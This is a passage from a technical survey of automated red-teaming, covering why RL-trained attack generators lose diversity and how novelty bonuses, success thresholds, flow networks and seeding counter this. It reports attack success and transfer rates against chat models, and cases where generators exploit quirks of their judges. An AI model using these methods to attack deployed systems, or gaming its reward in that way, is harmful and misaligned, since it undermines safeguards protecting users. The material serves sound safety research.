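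Neither restraint is strong enough to prevent narrowing. Clipping limits the incentive within one update, but 24 successive increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 80. Tava's KL penalty had a weight of 0.005. If that is β in the formula for the best generator, an attack that succeeds one percentage point more often than another has its relative probability multiplied by about 7. A ten-point difference multiplies it by nearly 500 million.

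### Why common successes crowd out rare ones

Even attacks that work equally well do not stay equally common. They receive the same advantage each time they appear, but common ones appear more often. Suppose two kinds of attack always succeed, but one makes up 30% of the output and the other 3%. In a group of 16, the first appears about 5 times on average and the second about 0.5 times, so the first receives ten times as much reinforcement. The second is missing from about 61% of groups, and in those groups the other successful attacks gain probability, some of which comes from the second.

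*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests this in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where every probability can be tracked exactly. The output that was most common at the start took over. When all outputs started equal, chance differences in sampling determined which one took over. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives a similar feedback loop for idealised training with no sampling error, in which a slightly more probable outcome pulls further ahead even if the rewards are equal.

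These results seem to contradict the formula, in which equally successful examples keep their original ratio, but the formula relies on a KL penalty. Lochab and colleagues left the penalty out. Without it, any mixture of successful examples is as good as any other, so nothing corrects a drift towards one of them. Tava's penalty does oppose the drift, but only weakly because its weight is so small.

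Larger groups would include rare successes more often, but they do not always preserve them better. *F-GRPO* (2026) compared groups of two, eight and 32 attempts on mathematical problems. Training with groups of eight moved the model furthest from correct solutions that had been rare at the start, followed by groups of 32 and then groups of two. Groups of two probably cause little change because both attempts often have the same result.

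### Narrowing in three training runs

Both Tava studies date from November 2026. In the first, Tava tried to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year when a generator and its target train against each other. The generator was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. After every two generator updates, Tava briefly trained the target to refuse the attacks that had just worked. To measure progress, Tava had each version of the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals and tested them against the original target, without this refusal training.

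After 24 updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial spread. First-attempt success had risen from 4% or less to well over half. The share of near-duplicates, which Tava defined as attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. The attacks had become much more alike, but most were still not close copies of one another.

The decline was uneven. In the first run, retention rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. This looks like the rise in the restaurant example, but some of it may be noise, because retention in the first two updates differed so much between runs. All three runs first fell below 0.75 between the 10th and 12th updates. The first run later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a single measurement can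 be misleading.

The mix of strategies changed too. An automatic classifier sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. One family grew from 14% of successes over the first three updates to 63% over the last three, while the family that had led at the start fell from 53% to 16%. Longer attacks do not explain the shift, because the growing family gained share among short, medium and long attacks.

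### Looking for the cause

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training. The *co-trained* version repeated the earlier procedure. In the *frozen-target* version, the target never changed. The *half-rate* version trained the target but halved the generator's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes it.

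| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The generator narrowed sooner against the frozen target than against the co-trained one, so the narrowing does not depend on the target learning to refuse attacks and leaving fewer that work. It first fell below 0.75 after ten updates against the frozen target and after 16 against the co-trained one, and the two versions ended at nearly the same level. Perhaps training the target made the generator's most frequent attacks less rewarding for a while, which led it to try others.

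The half-rate generator looks best in the table, but it had also learned less. After 12 updates, only 16% of its attacks worked. Comparing versions at the same success rate gives a different picture:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 | 0.51 | not reached |

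At the same level of success, the half-rate generator had kept less of its variety than the co-trained one. Slower training mostly delayed the loss of variety. These averages are rough because each version had only one to four measurements in each of the lower two ranges.

The co-trained generator also shows that success and diversity can improve together for a time. After eight updates, it succeeded within eight attempts on 92% of the goals, and its retention was still 1.105, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1.

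Tava then examined the successful attacks. If success had nothing to do with the type of attack, the successful ones would be about as varied as all the attacks together. In the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied at all 72 updates. Over the first three updates, the average distance between successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the distance between all attacks, depending on the run. The gap was present at the first update, before training had changed anything. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would be.

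Attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked more often. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar one that the previous version of the generator had written for the same goal. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed, averaged over updates 2 to 12. The advantage was almost the same in all three versions, and it did not shrink noticeably after the target was retrained. A generator that moves towards its past successes is therefore following a pattern that brings more reward.

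The share of the co-trained generator's attacks that began with the same four words rose from between 7% and 16% during the 7th to 11th updates to between 83% and 88% by the end. Over the last six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and those without it 52%, so the generator had nearly stopped producing attacks that worked only slightly less often. The formula for the best generator predicts this kind of behaviour, because with a weight of 0.005, a ten-point advantage in success rate is more than enough to drive out almost all other attacks.

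Attacks for different goals also became more similar. The average distance between them fell from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained version, so the generator was reusing much the same attack for every goal. A measure of shared three-word sequences barely detected this change, because even similar attacks had few such sequences in common.

### Six possible causes

Tava used these results to assess six explanations:

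| Possible cause | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse attacks | Narrowing came sooner with a frozen target | Affects the timing but is not necessary |
| Some attacks work better than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes did better in every version | Present, but the reason is unknown |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than the rest from the start | Fits the results, but not tested directly |
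| Each update uses only some of the attacks | The selected attacks were as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates do the damage | The half-rate version had none and still narrowed | Not the main cause, but may speed up the start |
| Longer attacks distort the measurement | Correcting for length raised final retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third explanations work together. If some attacks succeed more often, the reward steers training toward them, and repeated updates can make them dominant even if their advantage is modest. This is the most plausible account, and it agrees with the theory, but the evidence for it is indirect because Tava did not measure whether a successful attack became more probable after an update. A generator may also get better at a pattern by producing it repeatedly, in which case some of the pattern's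 higher success rate is a result of the narrowing and not its cause.

The three earlier runs fit this account poorly. If the reward drives the narrowing, strategy families over-represented among the successes should become more common at the next update, but in those runs this tendency was close to zero (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It was stronger in the three new versions (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The families may be too broad to show the narrowing, since in one of the earlier runs attacks within a family grew more alike while the mix of families became more even.

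Correcting for attack length had the largest effect on the half-rate version, raising its final retention from 0.705 to 0.84, so about half of its apparent loss may reflect longer attacks. The correction raised the frozen-target version's retention only from 0.519 to 0.57.

Each version ran only once, so the differences between them are uncertain. The co-trained and frozen-target versions had identical settings for the first two updates, before the target's training began, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. The early gap between them is still probably real, because four runs with a trained target had retentions between 0.70 and 0.89 after 12 updates, compared with 0.496 for the frozen-target version. The analyses after the 12th update, and most of the analyses of causes, were not planned in advance. The target's training was also light, at about 12 steps each time, and heavier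 training might have a different effect.

All the results depend on one judge and one embedding model. If the judge is biased towards a certain style, the generator may have learned to produce that style instead of finding real failures, and nobody has checked the labels by hand. Above all, neither study changed the reward, which would be the most direct test of the leading explanation.

Sinha and colleagues ran that kind of test on a much simpler problem, in which a program moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. With ordinary GRPO, the program ended up visiting only one region, even with a bonus for randomness. When the researchers divided each reward by how often that outcome occurred in the group, the program learned to visit all four. This supports the view that the reward causes the narrowing. However, the grid makes it possible to determine exactly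 when two outcomes are the same, which is hard to do with written attacks.

### Generators that start out narrow

Some variety is lost before any search begins. The formula multiplies each example's reference probability by a factor that depends on its success, so training starts from the variety that the reference already has. Modern language models often produce little variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city.

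A study of 14 language models traces the problem to two faults in how models rank and weight the next token. First, models rank many acceptable tokens below unacceptable ones, so a rule that keeps only the top of the list either excludes good options or lets in bad ones. Second, they give nearly all the probability to a few acceptable tokens, leaving the others in a long tail with many nonsensical ones.

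The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the *temperature*, which makes the model's output probabilities more even. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on tasks whose valid answers were all known, such as writing a string of random digits. All such strings should be equally likely, but the model produced a few far more often than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare strings more common but increased invalid output even more.

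The loss of diversity grows with the length of the output. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity as the effective number of valid outputs (again the exponential of the entropy) divided by the total number of valid outputs. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a model is required to almost never make an error, its diversity at least halves at each point where several continuations would be valid. Ten such points would leave less than a thousandth of the possible variety. Real models do not meet the assumptions exactly, but in the digit experiment the conflict between validity and diversity was sharper with four digits than with two.

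In another experiment, the researchers had a judge mark which tokens could lead to a valid text, and restricted the model to those for its first two tokens. The average embedding distance rose from 0.25 to 0.40, and Self-BLEU fell from 0.86 to 0.69. The results varied widely, but they suggest that the models could have written more diverse texts and rarely did.

None of these tasks involved adversarial examples, but the consequence for a search is easy to calculate. Each run in Tava's first study produced 36,864 training attacks. If the untrained generator writes a certain kind of attack once in a million attempts, and training does not make it more likely, that kind has less than a 4% chance of appearing in a run, and the reward cannot reinforce it unless it appears. Tava's instructions to the generator contained no strategies or examples, so all the initial variety had to come from the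 model.

### Settling on one pattern

A generator that learns from the target's replies can converge on a single formula even when the task is harmless. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMBER, a method that trains a generator to continue a conversation with the target. In one task, the target has just answered a factual question correctly, and the generator plays a user who tries to make it take the answer back. In one example, the target said that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open, then apologised and named Alexander Zverev after two indignant messages from the generator.

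Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model as the generator, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. It settled on one kind of complaint, which repeated an answer back to the target and declared it wrong. This worked 51.6% of the time. The generator converged on this pattern even though the researchers had asked it to state a strategy before each message, partly to widen the search. They report that methods like this one, which learn from the target's replies as they go, tend to end with a single pattern. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters its most successful examples, can narrow similarly.

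For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained another generator to imitate 140,000 ordinary conversations, without rewarding it for failures. Its messages were more varied, but on average only about 10% made the target retract a correct answer, compared with about 45% for EMBER. The researchers judged variety by reading the examples and give no diversity scores, so it is unclear how much more varied the messages were.

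They also trained separate generators, each on a single conversation. These still succeeded on about 30% of the full set on average, but the result depended heavily on the conversation used. Different conversations led to different patterns, some of which rarely worked elsewhere. Each generator was narrow, but together they found several ways to make the target fail.

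## Rewarding novelty while the generator trains

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives no extra reward for finding a new kind of failure. Researchers have encouraged novelty during training in four main ways: adding a reward bonus for new examples, maximising novelty while keeping success above a minimum, no longer rewarding examples already found, and training the generator to produce each example with probability proportional to its reward.

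### Pushing image perturbations apart

The idea is older than chatbots. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a generator of *universal perturbations*, single noise patterns that change an image classifier's answer on most pictures. The generator turned ten random numbers into a pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Training minimised

loss = −log(1 − q) + λ × (diversity loss),

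where q is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original answer. For the diversity loss, the researchers added two different patterns to the same picture and took the negative of the distance between the classifier's two outputs. Because they compared outputs and not pixels, two patterns that looked different but had the same effect on the classifier did not count as diverse.

They trained three generators against ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 labels. As their measure of diversity, they counted the labels that made up 95% of the classifier's answers to the altered pictures:

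| Diversity weight λ | Answers changed | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Diversity at first increased with little loss of success. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 10 added only 33 more labels and lowered the success rate by another 10.4 points.

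### A bonus for new prompts

Mopuri and colleagues compared only patterns from the same training batch. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each new prompt with every earlier one from the same training run. A stored collection of this kind is called an *archive*. Their reward for a prompt y was

r − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − c ln π(y) + w₁N₁(y) + w₂N₂(y).

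Here r is the judge's score, and the next term is the usual KL penalty. The term −c ln π(y) is an *entropy bonus*, which is larger for prompts the generator rarely writes. N₁ is minus the BLEU overlap between y and the archive, and N₂ is minus the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. The researchers set both novelty weights to 1, c to 0.01 and β to 0.001.

The entropy bonus alone can't do the work of the novelty terms. It has no memory, so a generator can collect it by choosing evenly among a few old prompts. The formula for the best generator also shows how little it protects variety at this weight. Without the novelty terms, the best generator writes each prompt in proportion to

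π₀(y)^(β/(β + c)) × e^(r/(β + c)) = π₀(y)^(1/11) × e^(r/0.011).

If two prompts work equally well but one was 1,000 times rarer in the reference, it ends up less than twice as rare as the other. But an advantage of 0.1 in the judge's score still multiplies a prompt's probability by almost 9,000, so the generator would concentrate on the highest scorers.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the generator. One target was a version of GPT-2 that continued film reviews. The other two, another version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, followed instructions. A hate-speech classifier judged the targets' replies. All these models were small or dated even in 2024. The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, with zero-shot and few-shot generation, and with a method that rewarded variety in the target's replies.

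On the film reviews, the novelty bonus made the prompts more varied and left the success rate about the same. On both instruction-following targets, it also raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts were harder to find there, so a generator that explored more also succeeded more. Rewarding varied replies increased the variety of prompts less, because the generator could send nearly the same prompt again and get a different reply.

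They also tried simpler remedies on the film-review task. A larger β increased diversity but reduced success. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2 increased diversity, but less than the novelty bonus did. The entropy bonus slightly improved embedding diversity and left Self-BLEU unchanged. All three additions together produced the most varied prompts.

The researchers measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same quantities they had rewarded, so the generator may partly have learned to rephrase its prompts. They also scored all the prompts written during training, which is right for collecting a test set but doesn't show how varied the final generator's prompts were.

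Later methods keep this general design but change the details. *RedRFT* (2025) benchmarks five such generators on shared code. One of them, CALM, rewards novelty in the intermediate states of a prompt instead of in the finished text.

### Novelty above a minimum success level

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, pointed out that a tester hardly cares whether the judge scores a failure at 0.83 or 0.96. A generator that keeps raising the score is chasing a difference of little value, and it gives up variety to do so. They therefore made success a requirement instead of a goal. Their generator maximised the novelty terms, with the entropy bonus and KL penalty still in place, subject to

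average judge score ≥ d.

A similar requirement kept the text readable. To train under the success requirement, they maximised

novelty reward + λ × (average judge score − d)

and let λ change as training went on. Leaving out a small momentum term, each update multiplies λ by e^(0.2 × λ × (d − average score)). Suppose d is 0.7 and λ is 1. If the average score is 0.5, λ rises by 4%, which puts more weight on success. If the average is 0.9, λ falls by 4% and novelty counts for more. Success oscillated around the threshold during training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this helped, because each period of low pressure gave the generator a chance to leave the pattern it had settled on.

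Their other change was to compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours in the archive, not with the whole archive.

The generator and the target started as the same small instruction-following GPT-2, and each run produced 512,000 prompts. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues lowered the success weight in the curiosity method until its success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's at each threshold. The table gives averages over three runs, with diversity measured only among successful prompts. Higher numbers mean more diversity in all three columns.

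| Method | Successful prompts | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
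| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The *Vendi score* measures the effective number of different prompts in a set, based on the similarities between their embeddings. The published scores are all below 1, the minimum possible value, so Zhao and colleagues seem to have divided them by the sample size. If so, 1,000 prompts from the curiosity method at its default weight were as diverse as about 76 completely different prompts, and 1,000 from DiveR-CT were as diverse as about 110.

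Adding a novelty bonus produced by far the largest improvement. It raised the mean embedding distance more than tenfold and lowered success by less than two points. Moving from the curiosity method to DiveR-CT brought a smaller improvement. At the highest success level, the difference in embedding distance between the two methods is within the margin of error, although their Vendi scores are clearly further apart.

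The requirement applies to the average, so the generator can meet a threshold of 0.7 with about 70% clear successes and 30% clear failures. The success rates in the table are close to the thresholds, which suggests that something like this happened. A tester who wants every example to work still has to filter the output.

DiveR-CT also made the success rate easier to control when the target changed. Against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which were much harder to provoke, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply at its default weights. DiveR-CT raised λ until the average score met the requirement, so it could match the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning while remaining more varied.

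### Withdrawing the reward for known examples

A simpler way to discourage repetition is to pay for each discovery only once. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method called Defender that blocks the reward for prompts already found. In its simplest form, the rule is

reward(y) = r(y) if y is new, and 0 if y is in the archive.

Under this rule, the best prompt loses its value once the generator has found it, so a generator that maximises reward has to search for different prompts instead of repeating the same one, as it could under ordinary training. The paper reports that Defender made existing reinforcement-learning generators both more effective and more diverse.

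It is hard to decide what counts as "already found". A rule that blocks only exact copies lets the generator collect the reward again by adding a word, but one that blocks everything similar may also block a request that exposes a different bug in nearly the same words. Training the target to refuse attacks that have just worked also lowers the reward for those attacks, but Tava's generators still became less varied under a light version of this training.

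The same paper also proposed Teamplay, which trains two generators together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward. This pushes them towards different parts of the prompt space. The term doesn't reward variety within either generator's output, so in the worst case each could produce only one pattern.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to train the generator to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, rather than to seek the highest reward. If three prompts have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the generator writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A *generative flow network* is a model trained to sample this way.

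Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied the method to chatbots. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied mathematical solutions.) They defined the reward of a prompt as

R(y) = e^(s(y)/β) × π₀(y)^(1/γ),

where s(y) is the average logarithm of the judge's score over five replies from the target. With their β of 0.1, the first factor is the typical score raised to the tenth power. A prompt that always scores 0.9 therefore gets about 357 times the weight of one that always scores 0.5. Averaging logarithms also favours consistency, since a single reply scored at 0.01 among four scored at 0.9 pulls the typical score down to 0.37.

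Training minimised the *trajectory balance* loss for each prompt:

loss = [ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y)]².

Z is a number that the program learns along with the generator, and it should approach the sum of all rewards. The loss is zero when π(y) = R(y)/Z. In the example with three prompts, Z is 10. If the generator writes the best prompt 90% of the time, then Z × π(y) is 9 but the reward is 6, so training makes that prompt less probable even though it works best. *Stable-GFlowNet* identifies estimating Z as a frequent cause of unstable training. Comparing two prompts avoids the estimate, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities.

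### Why the same target can give different results

Lee and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes R(y) equal to π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/β). Apart from the constant Z, this is the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the judge's score as the measure of success. Sampling in proportion to reward can therefore aim at the same distribution as KL-regularised training, which often narrows the generator's output. Lee and colleagues also note that, for text, these networks are equivalent to reinforcement learning with maximum entropy. Any gain in variety must therefore come largely from how the generator learns the distribution.

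Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the generator on prompts it has just written, so a rare success may appear once and then be lost. Lee and colleagues took about half of their training examples from a store of earlier prompts, so a rare success could influence training many times. They sampled the rest from the current generator, often at a randomly chosen temperature.

The other difference is a second stage, called *smoothing*. The researchers kept every prompt written during training that had a judge's score above 0.7 and a reasonable probability under the reference. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate these prompts, giving each the same weight. The result resembles Dymetman's filtered model, in which every successful example counts equally.

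Smoothing was necessary because the reward is hard to balance. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts that the judge scored almost equally. The reference gave the shortest one a log-probability of −26 and a longer one −83. With γ at 1, the short prompt gets more than 10²⁴ times the weight of the longer one. Sampling in proportion to this reward can favour short, predictable sentences for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A lower β would give the judge's score more influence, but then the generator tends to exploit quirks of the judge. When they tried β at values from 0.01 to 1, the first stage alone lost either much of its diversity or much of its success. After smoothing, diversity and success both stayed fairly high at every setting.

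The generator was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which the researchers had first trained on 3,003 known attacks. They tested five targets: GPT-2, Dolly, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their baselines included ordinary reinforcement learning and their own run of the curiosity method. For generators trained against Gemma, they also sent 1,024 prompts to other models:

| Method, trained against Gemma 2B | Success on Gemma 2B | Success on Llama 2 7B | Success on Llama 3 70B |
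|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flow network, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Flow network with smoothing | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest success rate on Gemma but wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of the ten other models, a version of Mistral. The flow network with smoothing had a success rate 13 points lower on Gemma but found prompts that worked on all ten.

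The first stage alone rarely succeeded against safety-trained targets, probably because it had too few successes to guide it well. The second stage, smoothing, needed the first to find prompts worth imitating. Against Llama 2, the first stage collected 9,021 good prompts, and imitating them gave a success rate of 62.7%. When the researchers used the curiosity method to collect prompts instead, they found none.

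Smoothing was also quick, taking about two hours against Llama 2, compared with almost 42 hours for the first stage and more than four days for the curiosity method. To adapt the generator to a new target, the researchers could rescore the stored prompts on that target and repeat only the smoothing, which raised success well above that of the unadapted generator.

These comparisons test whole training recipes, so they do not measure how much each component contributes. For instance, the baseline for ordinary reinforcement learning used the judge's score rather than its logarithm. The targets date from 2024 or earlier.

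### Using varied attacks in safety training

Lee and colleagues also tested whether varied attacks make better training data. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six generators, produced refusals to them, and trained a separate copy of Gemma 2B on each set. Then they attacked every copy with every generator.

The copy trained on prompts from the smoothed flow network failed on 3.75% of new prompts from that generator. Copies trained on the other sets still failed on 81% to 92% of those new prompts, about as often as the untrained model. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop on any single benchmark was about one point. However, those benchmarks do not measure whether the model began to refuse harmless requests.

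The claim that this copy resisted the other reinforcement-learning methods needs qualifying. It resisted every prompt from ordinary reinforcement learning and the curiosity method, but so did all the other copies. The curiosity prompts had also failed on the untrained model, so they could not show an improvement. Few-shot prompts are a better test. They succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on the copy trained with the smoothed flow network, and in 15% to 18.5% of attempts on most of the others. This test is not fully independent, though, because the few-shot prompts and the flow network's starting data came from the same two collections of attacks.

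Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their small GPT-2 target. The model was most robust after training on successful prompts from DiveR-CT, less robust after training on those from the curiosity method, and least robust after training on those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A diversity term in a 2026 generator

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained a generator to accept any goal described in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using another language model to judge each reply against a list of questions written for that goal. They held back some goals as out-of-domain and used separate detection programs to measure success on them. Their best generator trained without a diversity term succeeded on 85% of attacks for the training goals, up from 34% before training. On the held-back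 goals, success rose from 21% to 29%.

Training made successful attacks slightly less varied on average, but the better generators lost less variety. Among the trained versions, those that succeeded more often also produced more varied successful attacks. Better exploration may have improved both success rate and variety, as Hong and colleagues suggested for their own targets.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward term for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B was both target and judge and training made one pass through the data, success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on the held-back goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model. When Gemma 3 12B was both target and judge and training made three passes, training collapsed and the generator hardly ever succeeded.

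Each of the two settings was run only once, and they differed in target, judge and length of training, so the cause of the collapse is unknown. The design of the novelty term may have contributed. The term measures distance from the untrained model's attacks, not from the generator's own earlier ones, so a generator could earn the reward by repeating one unusual attack. It also works against the KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to the untrained model.

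The scale of the rewards may matter too. The researchers gave the success and diversity rewards equal weight, but they describe the reward for a successful attack as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. If it was 0.2, lowering average similarity by 0.2 was rewarded as much as making the target fail. When they read the attacks, they could not identify any new features in those from the generator trained with the diversity term, so it is unclear how much of the measured variety was just wording.

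### Setting the weight of the bonus

A bonus weight that suits one target can ruin the search on another. Suppose a generator for the navigation assistant can write familiar requests, which fail 60% of the time and have a novelty score of 0.2, or strange requests, which never fail and have a novelty score of 0.9. With a novelty weight w, the rewards are

familiar: 0.6 + 0.2w
strange: 0.9w.

The familiar requests earn more as long as w is below 0.86. If the developers improve the assistant so that it fails on only 20% of familiar requests, the limit drops to 0.29. A weight of 0.5 would have worked well before the improvement, but now it rewards the generator more for strange requests that expose nothing than for familiar ones. The curiosity method may have failed in this way against the Llama chat models.

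The natural starting point is to put both rewards on the same scale. Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked best for both novelty terms, which they attribute to the terms having the same range as the judge's score. For the entropy bonus, weights below 1 gave similar results, but a weight of 1 clearly reduced success. They warn that the best weights may depend on the model and the task.

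A tester should therefore try several weights on each new target, as Mopuri and colleagues did, or set a minimum success level and let the program adjust the balance. The minimum is easier to interpret, because the effect of a given weight depends on how novelty is measured. When Zhao and colleagues switched the curiosity method to nearest-neighbour novelty and left its success weight at 0.4, the success rate fell from 69% to 48%.

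Another option is to multiply the success and novelty rewards instead of adding them. The strange requests in the example would then receive no reward, because their success rate is zero. But the generator would also get no guidance until its first success.

### Why novelty stagnates as the archive grows

A bonus based on average similarity to the whole archive weakens as training continues. Suppose the archive holds 100,000 requests and the generator finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. If it then writes the same request 1,000 more times, the average similarity becomes

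(100,000 × 0.1 + 1,000 × 1)/101,000 = 0.109.

After a thousand copies, the request has lost less than 0.01 of its novelty bonus. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that with t prompts in the archive, repeating the last prompt lowers the bonus by at most 2/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The generator can therefore find one outlier and keep getting nearly the full bonus for repeating it. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the prompts' embeddings over time, those from the curiosity method drifted mostly in one direction, while DiveR-CT's covered the space more evenly.

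Comparing each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours fixes this problem. Once 16 copies of a prompt are stored, all the nearest neighbours of a new copy are identical to it, and its bonus is as low as it can be. Copies are less of a problem for the BLEU term, because it uses the closest match to each word sequence, which a single stored copy provides. But the term can still become less useful over time, because overlap rises with the number of stored texts.

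The measured benefit of using nearest neighbours was modest. With d at 0.7, DiveR-CT had a Vendi score of 0.123 with 16 neighbours and 0.117 with the whole archive, a difference within the margin of error. The whole-archive version had a higher mean embedding distance, 0.411 against 0.391, as expected, since it had trained on almost exactly that measure. A tester using only that measure would have chosen the whole-archive version, even though it did worse on the other three.

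### Recognising novel but ineffective output

The clearest warning sign is high diversity with no successes. In Lee and colleagues' test on Llama 2, the curiosity method's prompts had a mean embedding distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the smoothed flow network. None of the curiosity prompts worked, and the judge scored none of them above 0.2.

A high success rate is not enough either if the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues trained one version of their generator against Llama 2 with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the same type that Hong and colleagues had used. The generator found varied ways to fool the classifier. In the published examples, Llama 2 politely refused, but the classifier scored the replies between 0.72 and 0.96 because the refusals repeated the hostile subject. Llama-Guard, a model built to judge whether a conversation is safe, scored the same replies at 0.02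 or below.

Hong and colleagues' best-known result has a similar weakness. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2, although 16 people who each tried for five minutes had found none. One prompt asks about the best time someone has had playing college football. Llama 2 answered that college football is not a real or possible activity, and a toxicity classifier rated the reply 51% likely to be toxic. The reply is wrong and odd, but few readers would call it toxic.

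Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by rescoring all the prompts with a classifier that was not used in training. Under this classifier, the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, and DiveR-CT kept more of its success rate than the curiosity method did at all three levels. A second classifier can make the same mistakes as the first, so someone should still read a sample of the successes, especially those with the highest novelty bonuses.

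## Seeding the generator with varied goals and topics

With a novelty reward, the generator has to produce variety while also learning to cause failures. With *seeding*, the tester supplies the variety beforehand by choosing many goals, topics or source examples, and the generator only has to turn each one into a hard example. For the navigation assistant, the seeds might be 500 short descriptions of things the assistant could get wrong, such as the minimum rating, the opening hours or the price of parking. The generator receives one seed at a time and looks for a request on which the assistant fails in that way.

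### Variety of goals and variety of tactics

Seeding protects the variety between seeds because the tester decides how often each one comes up. The total variety, measured as entropy H, splits into two parts:

H(goal and request) = H(goal) + H(request | goal).

The first part is the variety among the goals, and the second is the variety among requests for the same goal. Training can shrink the second to zero but doesn't affect the first. Even a generator that has collapsed to one request per goal will produce 500 different requests from 500 goals, provided that each request pursues its own goal.

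Seeding with goals varies what the target should get wrong, but it does not by itself protect variety of *tactics*, the ways requests cause those errors. In the earlier example with plain, slang and filler-word requests, the best generator at β = 0.05 put a filler word before the rating 98% of the time. If filler words work as well on questions about cuisine, parking and prices as on questions about ratings, seeding with all four topics produces four sets of requests that nearly all rely on filler words. Seeding does preserve some variety of tactics when different goals call for different ones. But the attacks that Tava's generators wrote for different goals became more alike during training.

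OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction between an issue, an example of the issue, and the attack that elicits it. According to OpenAI, automated generators have typically struggled to vary the attack. They often repeat known strategies, or they find new ones that don't work.

### A separate grading rule for each goal

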